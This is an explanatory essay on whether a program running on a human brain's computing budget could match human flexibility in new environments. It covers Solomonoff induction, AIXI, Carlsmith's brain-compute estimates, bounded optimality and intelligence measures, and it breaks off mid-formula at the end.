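# Could an AI agent with a human brain's computing budget match human flexibility in novel environments? What universal induction shows and where it stops

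## The question and the ideas it rests on

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of ideal learning. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff founded it in the 1960s with a method for predicting any sequence that a computer program could generate. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it from prediction to action. Its ideal learner starts with no knowledge of its world and has unlimited computing power. People nonetheless cite the theory to support the claim that a real machine with no more computing power than a human brain could adapt to unfamiliar surroundings as well as a person.

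Suppose a person starts playing an unfamiliar video game that has no instructions. The screen shows coloured blocks, five buttons have unknown effects, and a number in the corner sometimes goes up. The person presses a few buttons, notices that one block moves, guesses that the yellow blocks are doors, and after some minutes is playing with a purpose. A program gets the same screen, buttons and score. Its running budget, the amount of computation it may use per second, is limited to what a human brain uses. Could any such program learn this game, and each new game after it, as fast as the person?

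A yes to that question can mean several things, and three claims need separate names:

- The existence claim: some program that runs within a human brain's computing budget matches human flexibility.
- The construction claim: people or machines can find such a program with resources they can obtain.
- The generality claim: such a program can be a general-purpose learner with little built-in knowledge of the world.

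Knowing that a program exists does not tell us how to find it. For a safe with a 30-digit combination, a program that prints the right digits certainly exists, and a beginner could type it in seconds if told the number. Finding it by trial takes up to $10^{30}$ attempts, or about 30 trillion years at a billion attempts per second, and knowing that the program exists does not shorten the search. A flexible game-playing program could be similarly hard to find. If it is a billion bits long, it is one of $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ strings of that length.

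The construction claim does not imply the generality claim either. Suppose engineers train a program on most of the text on the internet and on ten thousand existing games, and it then handles new games as well as people do. Its success may depend on regularities it learned in training, such as that keys fit doors, that things fall, and that a rising number is usually good. It might do badly in a game with none of these regularities. If every program that works is of this kind, the existence and construction claims are true and the generality claim is false. A cap on the running budget does not limit the development budget, which is the computation used in training.

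### Agents and environments

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each one, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action from everything that has happened so far. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. In the video game, the actions are button presses, the observation is the screen, and the reward is the change in the score.

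Legg (2008) gives a smaller example in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter. An agent guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and it keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two heads wins 81 per cent of rounds and guessing one head wins only 18 per cent. An agent that knows these odds can use the best policy from the start, but any agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn the odds while it plays.

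### Description length

A universal computer can run any program given to it as input. An ordinary laptop would qualify if it had unlimited memory and never broke down. The description length of a string x, written K(x) and also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and then halt.

Two strings of 1,000 bits can have very different description lengths. Suppose the first is 01 repeated 500 times. The Python line `print("01"*500)` produces it in 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits a character, so its description length is at most 120 bits on a machine that runs Python. Suppose the second records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A program can contain the whole string and an instruction to print it, which takes somewhat more than 1,000 bits. Almost certainly, no much shorter program can print it. There are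 fewer than $2^{990}$ programs of under 990 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings has a program that short.

The length of the shortest program that outputs a string depends on which universal computer runs it. For any given pair of computers, these lengths differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because each computer can run a translator for the other's programs.

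### The universal prior and Solomonoff induction

Legg uses the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 to illustrate the problem of what a learner should believe before it has seen much. Nearly everyone continues the sequence with 9, but the formula $2n-1+(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ also fits these four numbers and gives 33 next, so the data alone cannot rule it out. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations, and the advice to prefer the simplest comes from William of Ockham.

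Solomonoff's approach turns both maxims into arithmetic. A hypothesis h is any computable rule for generating data, including rules with an element of chance, and K(h) is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The universal prior gives each hypothesis the starting weight

$$w(h) = 2^{-K(h)}$$

Each extra bit halves the weight, just as it halves the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. No computable hypothesis starts at zero, and all the weights together come to no more than 1. The probability that the data begin with a string x is then the weighted sum of what all the hypotheses predict:

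$$\xi(x) = \sum_{h} 2^{-K(h)}\, h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the probability that h alone gives to x.

A small example shows how the updating works. A button is connected to a lamp, and there are only three hypotheses. The first, that the lamp lights at every press, takes, say, 5 bits to write down. The second, that every fourth press fails, takes 10 bits. The third, that every fourth press fails and so does every press after the twentieth, takes 20 bits. The raw weights are 1/32, 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. Rescaled to add up to one, they change as follows.

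| Hypothesis | Length | At the start | After press 4 (dark) | After press 21 (dark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lights | 5 bits | 96.97% | 0 | 0 |
| Every fourth press fails | 10 bits | 3.03% | 99.90% | 0 |
| Every fourth fails, and all after the twentieth | 20 bits | 0.003% | 0.10% | 100% |

The first three presses don't change the probabilities, since all three hypotheses predict light. Before the fourth press, the learner gives light a probability of 97 per cent, but the light doesn't come on. That observation eliminates the shortest rule. Because simplicity sets the starting probabilities, the longest rule begins with only about three chances in 100,000, but it is true and still wins once the evidence separates it from its remaining rival.

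Solomonoff induction is this Bayesian procedure with all computable hypotheses in the table instead of three. The probability it gives each possible next symbol is the weight of the data with that symbol added, divided by the weight of the data so far. If the data come from a computable source, its total expected error is finite, even over an infinite sequence.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, also acts: it weighs every computable environment by the universal prior, drops those that contradict its experience, and chooses the action that leads to the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in cycle k as one formula:

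$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the universal computer, and q is a program that might be the environment, with length $\ell(q)$. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would answer the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the observations and rewards in question, so it excludes any program that gets the past wrong. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. AIXI averages over what the environment may do, chooses the best action for each case, and repeats this for every cycle until the end of its life. In the unexplained video game, AIXI would consider every program that could be running the game and every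 sequence of button presses.

The formula contains no facts about blocks, doors or gravity. Hutter compares AIXI to an extreme newborn, with essentially no knowledge of our world and a universal ability to learn. He remarks that an AIXI robot without a teacher at the start would run out of battery.

### Uncomputability and limit results

No computer can run any of this exactly. To find K(x), one would have to run all the short programs and see which of them print x. Some will still be running after a million steps and may yet print x, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will ever halt. An estimate of K(x) can therefore only fall as the search goes on, and nothing shows when it has reached the true value. An estimate of the universal prior can only rise, because each newly discovered program that produces the data adds to the data's weight, and nobody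 can tell how much weight is still missing.

An algorithm can approach some uncomputable quantities by repeatedly improving its answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity limit computable if some program can give a preliminary answer at any moment and these answers converge on the true value. The user never knows whether the program has run long enough. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI as usually defined is not, contrary to what Hutter had said in 2012. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and although either will do, establishing that they are tied may take forever. The other arises when the agent's lifetime is infinite, because the usual definition of long-run reward assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable version by defining long-run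 reward differently and having the agent settle for coming within a small margin of the best expected reward. Strictly speaking, an approximation to AIXI approximates something like this version.

This kind of convergence is a limit result, a theorem that describes what happens as time, data or computation grows without bound but gives no useful rate for finite amounts. Suppose an agent's shortfall from the best possible performance after t steps is $1/\log_{10} t$. The shortfall goes to zero as t grows, so a limit result holds, but it is still a tenth after ten billion steps and a twentieth after $10^{20}$.

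Much of the theory of universal agents has this form. Legg presents a theorem by Hutter showing that if any agent can approach the best possible performance throughout a class of environments, the AIXI-style agent for that class approaches it too. The theorem leaves open how long this takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that is limit computable and "weakly asymptotically optimal", meaning that its average shortfall shrinks to zero. This result involves two limits, because the agent's performance improves over its lifetime and the calculation of each action improves as the computer runs longer.

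### The argument from universal induction

The argument itself is short:

1. An ideal learner succeeds in every computable world.
2. Programs that a real computer can run approximate the ideal learner, and they get better as they get more computation.
3. Human beings reach human flexibility on the finite computation of a brain.
4. So an approximation of the ideal learner with a brain's running budget should reach human flexibility as well.

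Hutter expressed a similar hope in 2012, encouraged by an approximation of AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind group that includes both Hutter and Legg, states the premises more cautiously. It says that AIXI is optimal over all computable environments and that some algorithms approximate it and improve with more computation. It takes this as some reason to think that present methods could go well beyond human level, but calls its arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The paper is about machines with fast-growing resources, while the argument about a brain-sized program uses the same premises but limits the program to a human brain's computing budget.

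Each step of the argument needs further support. The opening premise assumes that our world is computable, which Genewein and colleagues describe as widely accepted, though not undisputed. The premise also depends on what "succeeds" means. AIXI earns the highest average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, but it need not do best in any particular one. The argument therefore requires that this average be informative about performance in the environments where people show their flexibility.

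The premise about approximation depends on how quickly approximations improve with more computation. Hutter designed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, to outdo every agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl needs computation time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. A brain-sized computing budget helps only if there are approximations that need far less computation and perform well within that budget.

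The argument also moves from brains to approximations. The human brain shows that its computing budget is enough for a brain shaped by evolution and childhood, but further evidence or argument is needed to show that the same budget is enough for a program of another design. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because a suitable approximation might exist without anyone being able to find it. If the approximation must start from almost nothing, as AIXI does, it also has to satisfy the generality claim, which is more than the existence of a flexible program requires.

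## The brain's computing budget, and whether some program fits within it

Neurons exchange electrical pulses and chemicals and do no floating-point arithmetic, so any figure for a brain's running budget in FLOP/s is a translation from one kind of machinery to another. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate this figure in detail for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with help from more than 30 experts. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. That amount may be far more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying the only existing bridge over the river. The study may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

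### Four ways of estimating the running budget

Carlsmith puts most weight on a count of signals. A neuron now and then fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. If it takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to model the arrival of one spike at one synapse, the total is

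$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15})\times(0.1\text{ to }1)\times(1\text{ to }100)=10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The single operation at the low end adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The hundred at the high end allow for the rise and fall of a current after each spike, and a similar allowance covers several models of how synapses change as the brain learns. A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Simple rules for this take about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about a million. For $10^{11}$ neurons, the total is again between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

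Some older estimates were higher because they assumed 100 spikes per second, which the brain's energy supply makes unlikely. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Lennie (2003) that an average of only 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

A second method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can imitate, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes $10^9$ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and estimates based on neural networks that predict the firing of its cells are $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s for the retina alone.

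*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith's summary, gives a similar calculation based on the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs about $10^9$ operations per image, or $10^{10}$ FLOP/s at the ten images per second that a person can recognise. The calculation assumes that a classifier that sees as well as a person would be a hundred times larger and would do the work of one per cent of the visual cortex, or at most a thousandth of the brain. The whole brain would then need $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", and his lower and higher guesses give a range from $10^{13}$ to $3\times10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

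Physics gives a conditional upper limit on the computation needed to match a brain. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most $7\times10^{21}$ bits per second. With the same power, an ideal computer that erased eight bits per 8-bit operation could perform about $10^{21}$ operations per second. This limits the brain's requirement only if one such operation can replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit or so. In theory a machine can compute while erasing almost no bits, although two of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected the brain to erase many.

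The last method estimates the brain's computation by comparing its data traffic with a chip's. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested it in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. He roughly estimated that neurons send about $10^{11}$ bytes per second to their neighbours and $10^9$ across the brain. The V100, a graphics chip of that time, moves more data at both distances and performs $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. If evolution balanced communication and computation about as well as chip designers do, the brain computes no more than the chip. Carlsmith did not check these numbers and gives them little weight.

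| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Retina, from edge and motion detection | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Retina, from networks that predict its cells | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| Visual cortex, from image classifiers | $10^{13}$ to $3\times10^{17}$ |
| Energy limit, for 8-bit operations | at most about $10^{21}$ |
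| Data traffic, compared with a V100 | $10^{14}$ or less |

Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed. He adds that he is not a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may favour low estimates.

### Complicated neurons, memory and bandwidth

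A single neuron may do more computation than the spike count suggests. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex. Predicting the model neuron's output to the millisecond from the same input signals took a network of seven layers. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage already present. When the researchers removed its voltage-dependent currents from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) needed a single artificial unit to imitate the simplest textbook neuron.

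Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network would need at the scale of a brain. The network performs nearly ten million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or about $2\times10^{10}$ FLOP/s. For $10^{11}$ neurons, the total is $2\times10^{21}$ FLOP/s, two million times his central figure.

He does not treat this as strong evidence, for three reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues regard the size of their network as an upper bound, since a longer search might turn up a smaller one. They also asked for the neuron's exact voltage and the timing of individual spikes, and the brain may not depend on either. Finally, a system that takes a lot of computation to predict need not do anything equally useful; a hurricane, for example, cannot do the work of the supercomputer that predicts it. The researchers proposed testing the question directly by teaching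 a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but Christiano doubted that a neuron could do it.

The spike count also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond needs $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

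A program also needs enough memory and bandwidth. If each synapse's strength takes about a byte, the brain's $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses hold 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Carlsmith estimates that storing this would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100 chips, although ten of them supply his central figure for computation. Nvidia's newer H100, from 2022, reaches that figure with one chip, performing about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing even $10^{14}$ synapses would take more than a thousand. If the computer must fetch one byte for every arriving spike, it needs to fetch $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ bytes per second, and an H100 can fetch about $3\times10^{12}$. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, and he warns readers against drawing conclusions about particular machines from his figures.

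The budget also has to include memory for a more basic reason. A program with unlimited memory could store the right action for every possible history of observations and look it up with hardly any computation. To cover every history of ten 1,000-bit observations, the table would need $2^{10{,}000}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The existence claim is interesting only if it excludes such programs.

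### The development budget

Producing a program usually takes much more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about $10^{10}$ operations to classify one picture but took about $10^{19}$ operations to train, a billion times as many.

A person's development budget depends on where one starts counting. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s until that age performs

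$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times10^{9}\ \text{s}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

With the wider range for the running budget, the answer ranges from $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$. But evolution shaped newborns' brains, so they do not start from nothing. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, also estimated evolution's computation in her 2020 draft report on forecasting AI from biological anchors. She multiplied about $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, for all the nervous systems alive at a typical time, by the roughly $10^{16}$ seconds since animals first had neurons, and got $10^{41}$ FLOP. Most of that computation took place in tiny animals going about their lives. The estimate is the computation needed to rerun the whole process, and a more direct search might need far less.

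Current training runs lie between these two figures. Meta reported using $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, which is about 38 lifetimes at the central estimate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, training runs would have grown from Llama's size in 2024 to nearly $10^{27}$ FLOP by late 2026, which is close to a thousand lifetimes but still a hundred trillion times less than Cotra's figure for evolution.

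The running cost of a language model is easy to estimate when its developer publishes the number of active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that the model uses for each token, or fragment of text. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek stated that its model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At 50 tokens per second, it therefore needs about

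$$2\times(3.7\times10^{10})\times50=3.7\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

and somewhat more when it has a long text to keep track of. This is less than half a per cent of the central estimate for a brain, and below even the bottom of the $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ range. Training costs about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes some $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. On the central estimates, then, the model runs on a small fraction of a brain's computation after a training that used about three lifetimes' worth.

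The comparison with the brain depends on how long the model works on each decision. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before one move in a game, it uses about $1.5\times10^{15}$ FLOP, as much as the brain uses in a second and a half. A harness that runs many copies in parallel multiplies that figure, so we need to know how much computation produced a result on unfamiliar tasks before we can say the system fits within the brain's computing budget.

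As algorithms improve, programs also need less computation to do the same work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running models with published parameters to about a third each year, at a fixed level of ability. If the savings came entirely from using fewer operations and continued at that rate for four years, a program that now needs $10^{17}$ FLOP/s would need just over $10^{15}$. The trend has to end at some minimum, but nobody knows what that minimum is, and Carlsmith's method cannot determine it.

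### The existence argument

These estimates allow a more careful argument for the existence claim than the one from universal induction. It has three premises:

1. The brain's behaviour is computable to the precision that good performance needs.
2. Some computation that performs as well as the brain fits within the running budget.
3. The program may start with whatever knowledge it needs.

If all three hold, some program within the budget matches human flexibility. The argument is based on the brain as a working example and doesn't involve simplicity, prior probabilities or AIXI.

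#### Is the brain's behaviour computable?

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known opponent of the first premise. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, and that mathematical understanding therefore cannot consist in following such a system. He suggests that understanding depends on unknown physics, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he proposed that this physics acts through quantum effects in microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells.

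Most critics reply that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and that mathematicians cannot always tell whether a system is. If a very complicated program described a mathematician's own reasoning, she could not reliably tell that it never contradicts itself. The physicist Max Tegmark challenged the physical proposal in 2000, calculating that delicate quantum states in the brain would collapse within $10^{-13}$ seconds, while neurons work over milliseconds.

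Even if Penrose were right about mathematical insight, the premise would still hold in a weak form. A person lives for a limited time, and the senses distinguish only finitely many inputs in that time. A person's behaviour can therefore be written as a finite list of responses, or of probabilities for responses, and a program can always contain a finite list, though it might be the absurdly large lookup table described above. Non-computable physics in the brain would cast doubt on the second premise, because there might be no compact way to reproduce what the brain does.

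To match human flexibility, a program has to perform as well as a person in new environments, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do next, which might be impossible. Carlsmith mentions an artificial network of spiking neurons in which changing one spike altered the whole pattern of activity within half a second. Real brains constantly tolerate such disturbances, since many synapses pass on a spike only with a certain probability. Two runs of a good simulation could differ in every detail and still play an unfamiliar game equally well, just as one person might on two different days.

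#### Does the computation fit?

The most literal way to satisfy the second premise is emulation, reproducing the brain's own mechanisms on a computer. The computing power required depends on how much detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that an emulation would need $10^{15}$ FLOP/s if it only had to follow populations of neurons, and $10^{43}$ if it had to follow the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to require between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP/s. If they were right, a faithful copy of a brain would need at least a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure.

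A program can avoid much of this overhead if its programmers know what a circuit computes. Carlsmith describes a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects. Its chemistry and electrical currents appear to compute logarithms, sums and products, which a computer can do in a few operations without modelling any chemistry. Similarly, one can play *Donkey Kong* by simulating every transistor of the old processor that ran it, or by rewriting the game for a new computer, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation. But neuroscientists do not yet know what most of the brain's circuits compute, so nobody can say how much of the detail a program could leave out.

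No brain emulation has yet settled the question. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations, and a scientist working on such a simulation told him that existing models captured less than half of the animal's behaviour.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, from a newly completed map of its wiring. They gave every neuron the same simple firing rule, and the model still predicted which neurons respond when the fly tastes sugar and which ones start its feeding movements. This supports the low estimates, because simplified neurons with the right wiring reproduced part of what the animal does. However, the model does not learn, as an agent in an unfamiliar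 environment must.

In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about half a billion synapses. A human brain has around a million times that volume. The same year, a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons in biological detail, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation ran slower than real time, although Fugaku performs about $4\times10^{17}$ FLOP/s, and it does not yet reproduce a mouse's behaviour. A human brain has some ten thousand times as many neurons as the simulation. By late 2026 nobody had emulated a whole mammalian brain from a scan.

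The second premise thus rests on estimates and partial imitations. The case for it is reasonable but far from secure at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and fairly strong at $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, since only the most demanding estimates are higher than that.

#### What may the program know at the start?

The third premise only makes explicit that the existence claim allows the program to start with the equivalent of an adult's synapses, including everything that evolution and thirty years of experience put into them.

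This makes the existence claim easier to defend but less useful for building the program. At about five bits per synapse, the connection strengths of one adult brain take between $5\times10^{14}$ and $5\times10^{15}$ bits to record. A programmer would have to get them from a brain or from some learning process, and that process counts against the development budget. The premise also doesn't support the generality claim, because a copied adult starts with a great deal of knowledge about the world.

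A newborn's brain would be a better example for the generality claim, and the genome gives a rough idea of how much knowledge it can contain. Three billion base pairs at two bits each make about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strengths of $10^{14}$ synapses. Most of an adult's detailed knowledge must therefore come from learning. But 750 megabytes can hold a great deal about the kind of world humans live in, including what to attend to and how to learn from it.

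### A best program for every machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave the idea of an ideal program on limited hardware a precise form in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Earlier theory had asked which action is best, as if working out the answer took no time. They asked instead which program is best for a given machine. Let M be the machine, $L_M$ the set of programs that it can run, E the environments that the agent may meet and U the measure of success. The bounded-optimal program is

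$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell\in L_M}V(\ell,M,E,U)$$

where V is the success to be expected when M runs program $\ell$ in those environments.

Suppose a machine has one second for each move in a game and forfeits if it takes longer. One program finds the perfect move in three seconds, so it always loses. Another applies a rule of thumb in half a second and wins 60 per cent of its games. The win rate already reflects the time each program spends thinking. If no other program that fits on the machine wins more often, the second program is bounded optimal, although its moves are often poor.

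A machine with finite memory always has a best program. It can hold only finitely many programs, each with some expected score, so at least one must have the highest score. But this doesn't show how good that program is. The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator, whose best program is not flexible.

To conclude that the best program on a brain-sized machine matches human flexibility, we need to show that at least one program on that machine does. The best program then does at least as well by definition. The existence argument is meant to show that such a program exists, which bounded optimality alone cannot do.

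Russell and Subramanian also showed how to construct such programs in simple cases, including a machine that sorts letters as they pass on a conveyor belt. They defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if it does at least as well as the best program when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. But a program that needs a machine a million times faster could meet this standard and still exceed a human brain's computing budget.

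### What counts as a brain's budget

Whether it is a substantive claim that some program fits within the brain's computing budget depends on how the budget is defined. If "a human brain's computing budget" means enough computation to match the brain, and the brain's behaviour is computable, then the claim is true by definition, because calling a budget sufficient means that some program running within it can match the brain. Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is an estimate of a sufficient budget in this sense. It would be circular to call this figure the amount the brain "uses" and then present the existence of a program that needs no more as a discovery.

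Carlsmith distinguishes several other meanings of the brain's FLOP/s. One is the compute needed by a program that also works in a brain-like way, which depends on how close the resemblance must be. Another is the compute needed by a program that human engineers or their training methods could find. This may be much higher than the bare minimum, and it is the relevant figure for the construction claim. Carlsmith remarks that a figure for what is possible in principle is a guide to what superintelligent aliens could do with our computers, but gives very little indication of when we could do it ourselves.

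If the budget is set at 20 watts, whether a program fits within it depends partly on how efficient the hardware is. An H100 draws up to 700 watts for its $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so at the same efficiency 20 watts would supply about $3\times10^{13}$ FLOP/s. That is within Carlsmith's range but about 35 times below his central figure, before counting the power that a brain-sized memory would need. Better hardware would shrink the shortfall, so the claim that some program fits the budget could go from false to true without any new knowledge about minds or learning.

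If the budget is one particular chip, memory is likely to be a tighter limit than arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 needs less than half a per cent of an H100's arithmetic capacity to write 50 tokens per second, but its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and the chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory.

The existence claim is a substantial claim about minds only if we fix the budget without reference to the answer. One choice is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s with a petabyte of memory, which is roughly a byte per synapse on the high count, and enough bandwidth to use that memory. The claim could then be false, for instance if neurons are as complicated as the seven-layer networks suggest and no shortcut exists. But Carlsmith judges that this much computation is more likely than not to be enough, which makes the claim a moderately good bet.

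## What it means to match human flexibility in a novel environment

Even with the computing budget fixed, the claim that such an agent could exist is vague until we define human flexibility. One program might learn simple puzzles faster than any person but never finish a video game. Another might play a new video game well only because its developers had trained it on a thousand similar ones. Whether either program matches a person depends on which environments count, how much weight each gets, and what the program is allowed to know beforehand.

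### An average over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer could simulate. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the universal prior again, so simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

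A toy version with three environments shows how much depends on the weights. In the first, one of two levers always gives a reward. In the second, a lever gives a reward only if the agent pulled the other one last time. The third is a video game with keys and doors. Suppose their description lengths are 4, 6 and 10 bits, though real ones would be longer. Agent A keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded. Agent B plays video games well but is a little clumsy with levers.

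| Environment | Length | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lever pays | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Switching levers pays | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Keys and doors | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total with simplicity weights | | | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| Average with equal weights | | | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Agent A wins with simplicity weights because the video game, where agent B has a large advantage, has only about 1.2 per cent of the total weight. B wins with equal weights. B could also win with simplicity weights if the universal computer had keys and doors among its basic instructions, because the game would then have a shorter description and therefore more weight.

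Legg and Hutter want simple environments to count heavily in their intelligence score. They rank a basic table-keeping learner above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial regularities outside chess. But the same weighting makes the score a poor test of human flexibility. They describe the human brain as "quite specialised" for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. If a person would not, a program could equal a person's score and still be hopeless at every video game people can learn.

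The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Ockham's maxim as the reason for favouring simple ones. The weights are also difficult to use in practice because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that turning the definition into a usable test is not straightforward.

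Under this measure, an environment is new in that nobody tells the agent which one it is in. An agent that learns quickly collects more reward and scores higher. But the measure does not distinguish between learning the answers and already having them. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of stored responses would count as highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments.

### Skill for a given amount of knowledge and practice

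The software engineer François Chollet built a measure around this distinction. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" skill at any known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. If they can generate enough examples of a video game, a program that looks up the most similar stored situation will play it well while generalising hardly at all. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. Leaving out the average over possible courses of practice, each task contributes

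$$\text{value}\times\text{skill}\times\frac{GD}{P+E}$$

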